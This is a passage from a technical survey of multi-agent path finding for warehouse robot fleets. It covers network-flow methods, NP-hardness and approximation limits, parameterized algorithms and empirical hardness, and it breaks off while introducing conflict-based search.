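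The limit on vertices doesn't stop two agents from crossing the same edge in opposite directions. Yu and LaValle prevent such swaps by routing both directions through a shared link with room for one agent. A planner can also remove a swap afterwards by making both agents wait for that step and then having each follow the rest of the other's path. This saves two moves and causes no new collisions, because the fleet still occupies the same vertices at every step.

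If each agent has its own goal, the same exchange sends both agents to the wrong place. The network model must then include which unit of flow belongs to which agent, and finding a flow in whole units becomes NP-hard.

The planner must also set the number of copies of the graph. Yu and LaValle prove that $n+\ell-1$ steps are always enough for $n$ interchangeable agents, where $\ell$ is the largest distance between any start and any goal. In their construction, the agents set off one step apart. For 100 robots and a largest distance of 200 edges, this gives at most 299 steps. The planner can find the minimum makespan by binary search on the number of steps. To minimise total distance instead, it looks for the flow with the fewest moves, not counting waits.

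All these copies make the network large. A floor with 10,000 cells and a plan of 299 steps already give three million vertices.

### Amazon's linear program

Khan and Durham (2026) address this problem of scale at Amazon Robotics in *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges*. They write the task as a linear program, which minimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints. The variables give how much of a robot moves along each edge at each step, so in principle the optimal solution could send half a robot left and half right. Khan and Durham prove that some optimal solution always moves whole robots. This is because the constraints are totally unimodular, which ensures that every corner of the set of possible solutions consists of whole numbers.

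Their guarantee requires the graph to be connected and the robots, each with one target to fill, to occupy at most half of its vertices. Robots must also be able to wait anywhere. The penalty for waiting must be smaller than the penalty for moving, and it must be zero at the targets and nowhere else. Robots on two edges that don't share an endpoint must not interfere with each other, which rules out diagonal moves on a grid, for example.

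The penalty for waiting matters because the constraints don't forbid head-on swaps. A rule against swaps would destroy the property that keeps the solution from splitting robots into fractions. The best plan contains no swaps only because waiting carries a lower penalty for both robots than swapping. This makes the method a rare case in which avoiding collisions depends on finding the best plan. A suboptimal plan may still contain swaps, although a program could cancel them one by one as described above.

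The exact program is still slow. Planning 30 steps for 1,125 robots on a grid of 22,500 cells took an average of 478 seconds on a laptop. Khan and Durham therefore first solve an easier version of the problem, in which a single robot may be split across several routes. They discard the edges that carry little or no traffic in this version, then solve the exact program on the rest. On the same grid this took 67 seconds, and the plans were 6.5% worse than the best ones.

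They report that pruning removes about 60 to 80% of the edges in large problems and raises the cost by less than 10%. In their main series of 162 runs, it removed 57 to 68% on average, depending on grid size, and raised the cost by 5.9 to 9.0%. Too much pruning can leave no plan at all, as happened in 27 of 260 runs that tested different settings, but keeping more edges solved the problem each time. If a robot needs one second per step, even 67 seconds is more than twice as long as the 30 steps take.

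### Two groups are enough

Few fleets consist entirely of interchangeable robots. A warehouse might have loaded robots heading to packing stations and empty ones heading to shelves. Robots within each group could exchange goals, but a loaded robot could not trade with an empty one.

Minimising makespan or flowtime is NP-hard even with just two groups of robots that can trade goals within their group. Yu and LaValle prove this with the same road network as before. The robots for the variables drive from left to right and form one group, and the robots for the conditions drive the other way and form the second. Robots can't trade goals with the other group, and trading within their own doesn't let them finish any sooner. Geft later proved the same result for grids with obstacles.

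*Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* gave the first proof, on any kind of graph, that minimizing total distance is hard with two groups of agents. The proof is for stars of paths. It also starts from a problem about stacks, but the objects are distinguished only by color, red or blue, and the question is whether every object can reach a suitable place in a single move. This is hard because it can require splitting numbers into groups with equal sums. In Geft's example, 2, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 3 must be split into two groups that each add up to 8.

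Each number becomes a stack with that many red objects, which blue ones must replace. Another stack holds eight blue objects, which red ones must replace. At first, red objects can only move to an empty stack with eight places. To clear the stack of eight blue objects, a plan must first empty some number stacks to make room for them. Together, those stacks must hold at least eight objects, or the blue ones won't fit, and at most eight, or there is nowhere to put the red ones. So their numbers must add up to exactly 8, for example 2, 2 and 4. With longer lists of numbers, finding such groups is NP-hard.

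On a tree, it is easy to tell whether agents can all reach their goals without a detour when each agent has its own goal. The same question is hard for two groups of interchangeable agents, where the planner also has to decide which agent takes which goal.

### Flowtime when agents stay at their goals

A reduction to network flow efficiently solves the problem for a single group when the objective is makespan or total distance. For flowtime, it depends on what agents do after they arrive. Yu and LaValle noted in their paper on network flow that they knew of no such algorithm for the average arrival time, which is the flowtime divided by the number of agents. Ma (2026) explains why in *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard*. A fast flow algorithm finds the lowest flowtime if agents disappear on arrival, but the problem is NP-hard if they stay at their goals.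 Geft's later paper states that the reduction works for all three objectives, which is wrong for flowtime because its definition of MAPF requires agents to stay. Its hardness proofs don't rely on this statement.

Ma illustrates the difference on a graph with six vertices. Five form a row in the order a, L, c, R, b, and the sixth, h, is attached to c. Four interchangeable agents start at a, L, R and b. The goals are L, c, R and h, so the agents at L and R start on goals.

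If agents disappear on arrival, the one at R can finish at time 0. The agent from L moves through c to h, the agent from a moves to L, and the agent from b moves through R to c. They arrive after 2, 1 and 2 steps, so the flowtime is 5. If agents stay at their goals, the one at R blocks b's only way out, so it has to move on and let the agent from b take its place. The lowest flowtime is then 7.

In the usual network, a unit of flow leaves when it reaches a goal. When agents stay at their goals, each arrival blocks that vertex for the rest of the plan. Ma adds this rule to the linear program and finds that the solution can then split agents into fractions. On the six-vertex graph, the program reaches a flowtime of 6 by letting half an agent stop at L and half at R while the other halves keep moving.

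Ma's hardness proof uses the closed vertices to represent true and false. Each variable of a 3-SAT formula has two goals with an agent on each, and both agents can leave only through the same bottleneck. In a plan that meets the target flowtime, exactly one of them leaves, because they would collide in the bottleneck if both left, and a third agent needs one of the two goals to be free. The goal that becomes free sets the variable's value, and the agents for the formula's conditions can pass only through free goals.

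| Objective | Each agent has its own goal | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makespan | NP-hard | NP-hard | fast algorithm |
| Total distance | NP-hard | NP-hard | fast algorithm |
| Flowtime | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard if agents stay at their goals, fast algorithm if they disappear |

### What a fleet loses without the best plan

Every hardness proof in this section is about deciding whether a plan can meet a target, such as a makespan of 11. If no plan can, the agents only need more time or distance.

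A planner could ignore the loop of three rules and move all three lids to spare stacks, then A, B and C to their goals, then the caps, and finally the lids. That takes 12 moves instead of 10, so the robots on the star arrive after 13 steps instead of 11, without collisions. The same method works for every graph that Geft's construction can encode, and it never needs more than one extra move per edge than the best plan. A computer can write such a plan immediately, even when finding the best one would take too long.

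Step 2 of the argument against large fleets, that MAPF is NP-hard, is therefore true of finding the best plan. But this hardness limits only how efficiently the agents can move, not whether they can avoid collisions.

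## How close to the best plan a fast algorithm can come

How close a fast algorithm can come to the best plan depends on the layout. On arbitrary graphs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a makespan below 4/3 of the minimum unless P = NP. On open grids, fast algorithms can guarantee a makespan within a constant factor of the minimum, and for large grids with random starts and goals that factor is 1.5 or less.

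### Three steps or four

The limit of 4/3 comes from instances that last only three or four steps, where one extra step makes a large difference. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Payload Transfers and the Package-Exchange Robot-Routing Problem*, Ma, Tovey and colleagues (2016) turn a logical formula into a graph on which all agents can arrive in three steps if the formula has a solution, and otherwise need four. An algorithm with a ratio below 4/3 would have to return a three-step plan whenever one exists, so its output would show whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide.

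Each variable has two agents, one for true and one for false. Each agent can take a private road or a shared road, but the two shared roads cross at a vertex with room for only one agent. Choosing a value means sending that value's agent along its shared road, which leaves its private road free. Each condition in the formula also has an agent, which has to cross a private road and can do so on time only if that road is free. If the formula has no solution, the agents can still finish in four steps without collisions if all the variables' agents take their private roads and the conditions' agents wait one step before setting off.

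### From matching to traffic

Tan and Grastien (2025), in *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems*, reach the same limit from another NP-complete problem, three-dimensional matching. Suppose a company has equal numbers of drivers, vans and routes, and a list of the driver-van-route combinations that work. The problem is to decide whether some of these combinations together use every driver, van and route exactly once. Tan and Grastien's example, read this way, has drivers 1 to 3, vans 4 to 6 and routes 7 to 9. The combinations that work are 1-4-7, 2-5-8, 3-6-9, 1-4-8 and 3-5-7, and the first three are a solution.

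The reduction works as follows:

1. Each driver becomes an agent whose goal is three steps away.
2. Each combination becomes a road for its driver's agent. The road leads to a vertex for the van, then to a vertex for the route, then to the goal.
3. Each route has only one vertex, so two agents can't use the same route at the same time.
4. Each van has a separate vertex for every combination it appears in. If it had only one, an agent could arrive on one combination's road and leave on another's.
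5. A van with several vertices also gets extra agents, one fewer than it has vertices. They must pass through these vertices at the same moment as the drivers' agents, which leaves room for only one driver.

Van 5, for example, appears in 2-5-8 and 3-5-7, so it has two vertices and one extra agent. If drivers 2 and 3 both choose van 5, they fill both vertices and the extra agent arrives late. If the drivers choose 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9, everyone arrives after three steps, including the extra agents at vans 4 and 5. In general, a plan with makespan 3 exists if and only if the matching problem has a solution. An agent that drives backwards can't arrive within three steps, so the proof works for both one-way and two-way edges.

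The limit rises to 3/2 if there are two types of agents and each agent can take any goal of its own type. To show this, Tan and Grastien remove the last step of the drivers' roads and let the drivers' agents stop at any route. Deciding whether a makespan of 2 is possible is then NP-complete, and any longer plan takes at least 3 steps.

As the previous section explained, finding the minimum makespan is easy if all agents are interchangeable. But *Even Loose Proximity Constraints Make Makespan-optimal Unlabeled Multi-agent Pathfinding Hard* (2026) proves that deciding whether a makespan of 2 is possible is again NP-complete if the agents must stay close to one another.

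### How many agents can arrive

An operator might instead set a deadline and ask how many agents can meet it. In Tan and Grastien's construction, let $m$ be the number of drivers and $k$ the largest number of combinations that don't overlap. If every driver, van and route appears in exactly two combinations, at most $m+k$ agents can arrive within three steps. Finding more than $94k/95$ combinations that don't overlap is NP-hard in general. They conclude from this that no fast algorithm can always get more than 662/665 (about 99.5%) of the largest possible number of agents to their goals in time.

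This figure needs a small correction because the calculation assumes that $k$ is at least three quarters of $m$. The algorithm behind that assumption finds at least three quarters of the best matching, which may itself be smaller than $m$. However, $k$ is at least half of $m$, since there are $2m$ combinations and choosing one rules out at most three others. With this bound, the same calculation gives 284/285, or about 99.6%. Neither figure excludes a fast algorithm that always achieves 99%.

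On one-way graphs the limit is lower, and it applies even without a deadline. Tan and Grastien prove this using the problem of satisfying as many conditions of a 3-SAT formula as possible. The road network resembles Tan and Bercher's row of diamonds, but the agents that wait at each variable can never reach their own goals and only make way for others. A group of through agents must pass before the agents for the conditions, because the through group's goals lie at the far end of a single lane. The number of agents that arrive is the size of the through group plus the number of satisfied conditions.

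Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always satisfy more than 7/8 of the largest possible number of conditions. From this, Tan and Grastien deduce that no fast algorithm can always get more than 57/64 (about 89%) of the largest possible number of agents to their goals. The remaining agents avoid collisions but never arrive, so this limit affects progress as well as efficiency.

### Measuring delay alone

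Approximation ratios also depend on the measure. Ma (2021), in *A Competitive Analysis of Online Multi-Agent Path Finding*, studies agents that appear over time and vanish on arrival. One measure is latency, the total delay of all agents. An agent's delay is the time from its appearance to its arrival, minus the length of its shortest path.

The plan with the lowest flowtime also has the lowest latency, because the two measures differ by a fixed amount. But no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for latency, even if it knows about all the agents in advance. On Ma's hard instances, the lowest latency is zero if a formula has a solution. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with any constant ratio, however large, would then have to find a plan with zero latency.

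If agents appear without warning, unlimited computing time doesn't help. Ma gives an example on a square of four vertices. Agent 1 has to reach the opposite corner and can go either way round. One step later, agent 2 appears at the corner agent 1 has just reached, heading for the corner agent 1 started from. Agent 2 has to wait one step. With foresight, agent 1 would have gone the other way and avoided the delay. The latency is 1 instead of 0, an infinite ratio, but the makespan only rises from 2 to 3 and the flowtime from 3 to 4.

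Makespan can also be much longer than necessary if a planner may not change paths it has already assigned. Suppose 100 agents appear, one per time step, at alternating ends of a corridor with 100 edges. A planner that gives each new agent the earliest possible arrival sends them through one at a time, which takes 10,000 steps. With foresight, it could send all the agents going one way first, then the rest, and finish in 347 steps.

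### Constant factors on open grids

If $d$ is the longest distance from any agent's start to its goal, every plan takes at least $d$ steps. *Computing Coordinated Motion Plans for Robot Swarms* (2021) defines a plan's stretch factor as the ratio of its makespan to $d$. In *Coordinated Motion Planning* (2018), Demaine, Fekete and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm can always find a plan with a constant stretch factor on a rectangular grid without obstacles, provided the grid is at least two cells wide and three long. This holds for any number of agents, even if they fill every cell. Since the best plan also takes at least $d$ steps, the algorithm's plan is within the same constant factor of the best.

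The algorithm cuts the grid into tiles large enough that every robot's goal is in the robot's own tile or a neighbouring one. It exchanges robots that need to cross the same border in opposite directions. It then divides the remaining traffic into waves, with at most $d$ robots crossing any border in each wave, and sends the waves one after another. Once every robot is in the right tile, it sorts the robots within all the tiles at the same time. Each of these stages takes at most a constant times $d$ steps. *Constant-Factor Time-Optimal Multi-Robot Routing* (Yu, 2018) presents an independently developed algorithm with the same kind of guarantee for grids of any fixed dimension.

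Guo (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, calls the constants in these guarantees prohibitively high. One reason is the size of the tiles, which can be almost $24d$ cells wide in Demaine and colleagues' algorithm. Another is that neighbouring robots can't swap directly. Exchanging two robots in a full two-by-three block of cells takes three steps of rotating robots around loops within the block.

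Suppose robots fill a floor of 100 by 100 cells and none is more than 10 cells from its goal. The tiles should be at least 120 cells wide, so the whole floor becomes a single tile and the algorithm sorts all 10,000 robots. Even with the improved sorting method described below, this could take 1,200 steps, compared with a lower bound of 10.

Constant stretch also requires some room to manoeuvre. Demaine and colleagues show that the stretch factor may have to be on the order of $N^{1/4}$ when $N$ disks are tightly packed on an open floor instead of a grid. *Efficiently Reconfiguring a Connected Swarm of Labeled Robots* (2022) gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n}$ on the stretch factor for $n$ robots that must stay connected throughout. These bounds apply even to the best plan, so they don't limit the approximation ratio.

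### The Rubik-table method

*Sub-1.5 Time-Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Grids in Polynomial Time* (Guo and Yu, 2022) achieves much smaller factors using Szegedy and Yu's method for rearranging items in a table. The method needs only three rounds of moves, first within rows, then within columns, then within rows again.

Robots can't always move up or down to their goal rows and then sideways to their goals, because several robots in a column may need the same row. The first round prevents this by rearranging each row so that every column contains exactly one robot for each goal row. The nine robots in the example below are labeled by their goals, so robot A3 must end in row A, column 3.

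| Row | Start | After round 1 (within rows) | After round 2 (within columns) | After round 3 (within rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A3 A1 B2 | A3 A1 B2 | A3 A1 A2 | A1 A2 A3 |
| B | A2 B1 C3 | B1 C3 A2 | B1 B3 B2 | B1 B2 B3 |
| C | B3 C1 C2 | C1 B3 C2 | C1 C3 C2 | C1 C2 C3 |

At the start, the first column contains two robots for row A (A3 and A2) and none for row C. After round 1, each column has one robot for each row, so round 2 can bring every robot to its goal row. Round 3 then puts each row in order.

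To find a suitable first round, the planner picks one robot from each row so that all the picked robots have different goal rows, and assigns them to the first column. It then repeats this with the remaining robots for each further column. Hall's theorem, a classical result about matchings, guarantees that such a choice always exists, because every row holds as many robots as every goal row needs.

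The robots still have to drive to make these rearrangements. On a full floor, Guo and Yu sort each line by repeatedly exchanging neighbours that are in the wrong order. The planner divides the floor into small blocks and makes the exchanges in all of them at once. A computer search of all the cases showed that each round of exchanges takes at most seven steps, so a line of $m$ robots needs at most $7m$ steps. On a grid with $m_1$ rows and $m_2$ columns, where $m_1 \ge m_2$, the total is $7m_1 + 14m_2$.

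*Expected 1.x Makespan-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding on Grid Graphs* (Guo and Yu, 2024) reduces this to about $4m_1 + 8m_2$ by sorting four neighbours at a time. Sorting larger blocks might reduce it further, but checking the 13,824 cases for three-by-four blocks already took about two days.

If robots occupy at most a third of the cells, they can use lanes. Guo and Yu divide the floor into three-by-three blocks of cells and first spread the robots out so that no block holds more than three. They treat the robots as interchangeable during this stage, which makes it easy to plan. Before a move along the columns, the robots line up in the middle of their blocks. Each robot that has to leave its block then moves into the left or right lane, depending on its direction, and drives to its new block without stopping. Rearranging a line of $m$ cells this way takes at most $m+5$ steps, so the three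 rounds take about $m_1 + 2m_2$ steps.

With random starts and goals, the best plan takes about $m_1 + m_2$ steps, because on a large floor some robot almost certainly has to travel from near one corner to near the opposite one. The ratio is therefore about 1.5 on a square floor and about 1.17 on a floor five times as long as it is wide.

| Case | Makespan | On 100 by 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Full floor, 2022 method | at most $7m_1 + 14m_2$ | 2,100 |
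| Full floor, 2024 method | about $4m_1 + 8m_2$ | 1,200 |
| One-third full, any starts and goals | about $3m_1 + 4m_2$ | 700 |
| One-third full, random starts and goals | about $m_1 + 2m_2$ | 300 |
| Best plan for random starts and goals | about $m_1 + m_2$ | 200 |

These formulas leave out terms that matter less as the floor grows. The method also works with obstacles in a regular pattern, such as the holes in a parcel-sorting floor. In the 2022 tests, it planned for 45,000 robots on a grid of 450 by 300 cells in about 100 seconds, with a makespan around 1.5 times the lower bound or less. Push and Swap, the older algorithm from the section on whether a plan exists, often produced plans more than 100 times as long as the lower bound.

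The factor of 1.5 depends on trips being long. If every robot's goal is only a few cells away, the best plan may be very short, but the Rubik-table bound still grows with the size of the floor. Demaine and colleagues' guarantee covers that case, though with a much larger constant factor.

### Why the limits are compatible

Guo and Yu's ratio of 1.17 on long floors is compatible with the limit of 4/3 because the ratio applies to large grids with random starts and goals, while the limit covers every possible graph and every choice of starts and goals, including networks built to encode a formula. Demaine and colleagues also prove that finding the minimum makespan is NP-hard on empty grids, but the minimum in their hard instances is either $M$ or $M+1$ steps, where $M$ grows with the size of the formula. For $M = 100$, their proof rules out only ratios below 1.01.

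The ratio in Ma, Tovey and colleagues' construction likewise falls, from 4/3 to 31/30, if every edge becomes a road of ten edges. The agents for the conditions still only need to wait one step, so the best plan takes either 30 or 31 steps. Their proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always finds a plan at most one step longer than the best.

For a few robots moving among polygonal obstacles, *FPTAS for Polygonal Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a plan as close to the best one as the user wants. The bound on its running time is polynomial for any fixed number of robots $k$, but the exponent grows with $k^2$.

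### Approximate plans are still collision-free

The approximation ratio measures only time, so a plan with a ratio of 1.5 may take up to 1.5 times as long as the best plan, but it has no collisions. All these algorithms forbid robots from sharing a vertex or swapping along an edge at every step. (The Amazon linear program in the previous section was unusual in relying on the best plan to avoid head-on swaps.) Guo and Yu's assumption of random starts and goals likewise affects only the length of the plan. With an unlucky arrangement, the robots take longer to arrive, but they still don't collide.

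Even a long plan is quick to check for collisions. With 3,333 robots on the floor of 100 by 100 cells, a 300-step plan lists about a million positions, which a computer can check in seconds. If each step takes one second, the fleet takes about 100 seconds longer with this plan than with the best one.

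## How the difficulty grows with the number of agents

Each additional robot adds one path to the plan but multiplies the number of ways the fleet can be arranged on the floor, which makes the best plan harder to find. The added difficulty depends on the layout, and a few narrow passages can matter more than the number of robots.

### Joint positions

If $k$ agents share $n$ vertices, the first can stand on any of them, the second on any of the other $n-1$, and so on. Together they have $n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)$ joint positions. In each step, a robot on a square grid can wait or move in one of four directions, so $k$ robots have up to $5^k$ combined moves. On a floor of 100 by 100 cells, the numbers are:

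| Robots | Joint positions | Combined moves per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 2 | about 100 million | 25 |
| 5 | about $10^{20}$ | 3,125 |
| 10 | about $10^{40}$ | about 9.8 million |
| 100 | about $6 \times 10^{399}$ | about $8 \times 10^{69}$ |

One way to find a plan with the lowest makespan is to search for a shortest path through a much larger graph. Each vertex is a joint position of the fleet, and two vertices are linked if the fleet can get from one to the other in a single step. Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Algorithms and Lowerbounds for Multiagent Pathfinding*, call this graph the $k$-agent search space and say its size is the method's main drawback. On this floor, a computer can search the graph for two robots but can't list all the joint positions of ten.

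Coordination becomes hard when each agent has its own goal and the planner must find the best plan. A large number of joint positions doesn't make a task hard by itself, because some methods never search them all. Two examples are Push and Rotate and the flow method for interchangeable agents. Push and Rotate finds a collision-free plan whenever one exists, and the bound on its running time grows only linearly with the number of agents.

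### Keeping the number of agents out of the exponent

Searching all joint positions of $k$ agents on a floor with $n$ positions takes time on the order of $n^k$, ignoring the number of joint moves available from each. This is polynomial for any fixed number of agents, so the problem isn't NP-hard for ten robots, for example, unless P = NP. But with ten robots, doubling the number of positions multiplies the time by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

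Parameterized complexity studies whether an algorithm can avoid this. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ is any computable function, however fast it grows. Doubling the size of the floor then multiplies the time by $2^c$, regardless of the number of robots.

Evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm usually involves a class of problems called W[1]. One problem in this class, which Fortnow illustrates with Facebook, is to find $k$ people who are all friends with one another. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would yield one for this problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

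For $k$ agents that disappear on arrival, Bentert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the minimum makespan in time $(kn)^{O(k)}$, where $O(k)$ means at most a constant times $k$. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with $k$ as the parameter, so the exponent of $n$ probably has to depend on $k$.

The hardness proof uses a graph arranged in layers, with every start in the first layer and every goal in the last. The deadline is so tight that each agent must set off immediately and advance one layer per step. The agents are therefore always in the same layer as one another, and they avoid collisions if and only if no two of their paths share a vertex. Choosing such paths is W[1]-hard. Replacing each large junction with a series of forks extends the proof to graphs where at most three edges meet at any vertex. Fioravantes and colleagues had already proved a similar result for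 agents that stay at their goals.

Small improvements over taking turns are easier to find. Agents that disappear can always travel one after another, as in the 7-step plan from the first section. If the target is $\zeta$ steps shorter than taking turns, an algorithm by Bentert and colleagues finds a plan that meets it, or shows that none exists, in time $2^{O(k^2\zeta)} \cdot n^{O(1)}$, which is fast if both $k$ and $\zeta$ are small. When several agents have long trips, two of them can usually travel at the same time, for example one right behind the other, and this alone saves enough steps.

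They leave open whether such agents can always finish within $2d+k$ steps, where $d$ is the longest distance from any agent's start to its goal and $k$ is the number of agents. If the agents can, each extra agent adds only one step to this limit, unless it has farther to go than all the others.

### Layouts that suit a small fleet

Fixed-parameter algorithms exist for some layouts, the simplest being an empty rectangular hall. Eiben, Ganian and Kanj (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Coordinated Motion Planning*, give one that minimizes makespan and another that minimizes total distance. They prove that some optimal plan has a limited number of turns, and that the limit depends on the number of robots, $k$, but not on the size of the hall. For a robot that never loses time, the limit is $3k^k$ turns, which is 9,375 for five robots and 30 billion for ten, so a fixed-parameter algorithm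 is not necessarily practical.

The proof relies on the free space that a few robots have in a large hall, which corridors don't provide. In *Parameterized Algorithms for Coordinated Motion Planning*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2024) therefore look for "havens", areas around a junction where robots have room to pass one another. If a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor, the algorithm tries each nearby haven as its first stop. This gives a fixed-parameter algorithm that, on any graph, finds routes whose total length exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $k^5$, which is close to optimal when a few robots make very long trips.

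The same paper gives an exact algorithm for minimizing total distance that is fast when both the number of robots and the graph's treewidth are small. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A grid a few cells wide has a small treewidth however long it is, so the result covers a long, narrow yard, even one with shelves in it.

The same group later studied rooms with irregular outlines in *Coordinated Motion Planning is FPT on Discretized Simple Polygons* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026). The rooms can have any number of alcoves and bends, provided that nothing stands in the middle. The algorithm removes or simplifies parts of the floor that the robots don't need, until the treewidth is small enough for the earlier method. Like the earlier method, it minimises only total distance. It is still unknown whether a fixed-parameter algorithm exists for grids with holes, such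 as a wide warehouse floor full of shelves.

*Parameterized Algorithms for Multiagent Pathfinding on Trees* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for trees that finds a plan whose makespan exceeds the minimum by at most a polynomial in $k$. It runs in time $2^{O(k^2)} \cdot n^{O(1)}$.

None of these algorithms would help a fleet of a thousand robots. Even if $f(k)$ were only $2^k$, it would be about $10^{301}$.

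*Solving Multiagent Path Finding on Highly Centralized Networks*, by Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, gives a fixed-parameter algorithm that works for any number of agents. It applies to networks made up of a hub, in which every vertex links directly to every other, and a few vertices outside it. The running time grows steeply with the number of outside vertices, but only polynomially with the rest of the input. Agents in the hub can rearrange themselves in at most two steps, so the planner has to track closely only the agents that use the outside vertices. The paper suggests that processing areas in real networks resemble such hubs. A warehouse floor doesn't, because a robot on a square grid can reach at most four other cells in one step.

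### Short deadlines

The problem can be hard even when every agent has only a few steps to go. Fioravantes and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that deciding whether all agents can arrive within two steps is already NP-complete. The graph in their proof can be drawn without crossings, and at most five edges meet at any vertex. If agents could swap places along an edge, the two-step problem would be easy, but it would still be hard with three steps. Eiben and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard on full rectangular grids for a fixed makespan, which Fioravantes and colleagues give as 26.

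With two steps left, an agent has little to decide except which vertex to pass through on the way. The problem is difficult because thousands of agents make this choice at once, and each choice restricts what neighbouring agents can choose. Finding the best plan for a short window can therefore still be hard, so splitting a long plan into such windows doesn't necessarily make planning easy.

A deadline helps if there are also few agents. Fioravantes and colleagues solve the problem for $k$ agents and makespan $\ell$ in time exponential in $k\ell$ but only slightly more than linear in the size of the floor. A small limit on total distance helps however many agents there are. If the agents may travel 20 edges in all, for example, at most 20 can move. On a full grid, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the distance limit alone.

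### Number and density

A hundred robots take up 1% of a floor of 100 by 100 cells. Two random cells on this floor are on average about 67 steps apart, so if the robots are spread at random, each will find its next cell taken less than once per trip on average. With 3,000 robots, this happens about 20 times per trip. On a floor of 11 by 11 cells, a hundred robots would leave 21 cells free, and moving them would resemble solving a sliding puzzle.

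Robots without a goal of their own can also make coordination harder. In *Collision-free Movement on Grids and Beyond*, Molter and Zehavi (2026) study a task in which certain robots have to end up next to one another and the rest are movable obstacles. Minimising the total number of moves is NP-hard even if only two robots have to meet on a grid. In the proof, the two start at opposite ends of a long passage full of parked robots. Some parked robots must move to one side or the other, and the choice of side represents true or false. Others can withdraw only into a side passage that leads to a free cell.

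The number of parked robots in this proof grows with the size of the formula. Without them, the task is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of robots that have to meet. The task also becomes manageable if the two robots are close together. With a budget of $c$ moves, a planner can discard everything too far away to matter, leaving on the order of $c^2$ cells, however large and crowded the rest of the floor is.

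The difficulty also depends on what fills the cells. *MAPF-HD* (2025) tested several planners on small grids with up to 90% of the cells occupied. One planner finished sooner when pillars filled some of those cells, because it could leave the pillars out of its search.

### Why typical instances are easier

In a hardness proof, every agent is on a tight schedule and its choices affect many others, but on an ordinary floor, most robots never get near most of the others, so a planner can treat them separately. Suppose 100 robots split into 50 pairs, and each robot can only get in its partner's way. The planner then has 50 small problems with about 100 million joint positions each, or 5 billion in total, instead of $6 \times 10^{399}$. If robots from different pairs don't collide when each pair follows its best plan, those plans together form a best plan for the fleet.

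A bottleneck undoes this advantage. If all 100 robots need the same doorway at about the same time, each pair's plan depends on the others, and the small problems become one large problem. The star of paths in Geft's proof for trees is an extreme case, since every robot has to pass through a single vertex.

Experiments support this. Ren, Ewing and colleagues, in *Second Smallest Eigenvalue and Empirical Hardness of Grid-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem*, compared 36 maps of 32 by 32 cells. They placed 14 to 22 agents at random on each map, in proportion to its free cells, and timed a program that finds optimal plans. They also calculated a measure of each map's connectivity, which is close to zero if narrow passages almost cut the map into pieces. The hardest instances tended to be on poorly connected maps, although some of these maps were easy.

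They then widened some corridors of a maze from one cell to two, without changing the number of obstacles. The connectivity measure hardly changed, but the instances became much easier, probably because robots could now pass each other in those corridors.

*Betweenness Centrality in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ewing, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a different measure, based on how many shortest paths run through each cell. Instances tend to be harder on maps where many of these paths run through the same cells.

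*Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) shows that instances with the same map and number of agents can take the same program very different times to solve. For random 3-SAT formulas, the hard cases cluster at about 4.25 conditions per variable, where formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Nobody has found such a threshold for MAPF, and difficulty may not depend on any single number, because both the map and the agents' positions matter. Most studies also place the agents uniformly at random, unlike in real work.

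### Step 3 at peak load

Input size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which qualifies step 3 of the argument against large fleets, that nobody can reliably solve NP-hard problems for large inputs. Two robots on a huge floor are easy to coordinate, and so are a thousand robots that rarely meet, but a few dozen in a maze of one-cell corridors may be too many for an optimal planner.

A defender of step 3 could fairly object that any forecast based on random starts and goals is a poor fit for a busy warehouse, which is more like the maze. Shelves leave narrow aisles, and at peak load the robots all head for the same few stations. Chen, Harabor and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Flow Optimisation for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, wrote that all algorithms of the time struggled as the number of agents grew, mainly because they planned each agent's path as if traffic were flowing freely.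 Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who won a 2023 planning competition, wrote in *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* that it was still a research challenge to find *high-quality* plans for 10,000 agents, or for floors that are 97.7% full, with about one second of computing time per step.

Congestion is different from computational difficulty. If 100 robots need to go through a door in the same direction and only one fits per step, the last gets through after 100 steps whatever their order, as long as one goes through at every step. A simple rule therefore does as well as the best planner. Planning gets hard when robots also need to come the other way, or when the order in which they pass affects what they can do next. One-way aisles and separate entrances and exits can prevent much of this difficulty.

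Step 3 holds for an operator who needs the best plan every time, because no known measure reliably predicts which instances will be hard. An operator who needs only a collision-free plan doesn't depend on instances being typical, because Push and Rotate's polynomial bound covers every instance on an undirected graph with at least two empty vertices.

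## What central planners guarantee for thousands of agents

Push and Rotate finds a plan whenever one exists, but it moves agents one at a time, so most of a large fleet would always be waiting. Working fleets need planners that move many robots at once and take about a second per step. The main ones all produce collision-free plans given enough time, but they differ in whether every agent arrives, how close the plan is to the best one, and what the robots do if time runs out.

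### Conflict-based search

Conflict-based search, the standard method for finding optimal plans, starts by giving each agent its own shortest path, ignoring the others, and then looks for collisions. Suppose R1 drives from west to east and R2 from south to north through the same junction, x. Each trip takes two steps, and both robots would be at x at step 1. The planner records this conflict as two agents, a vertex and a time, and splits the problem into two copies:

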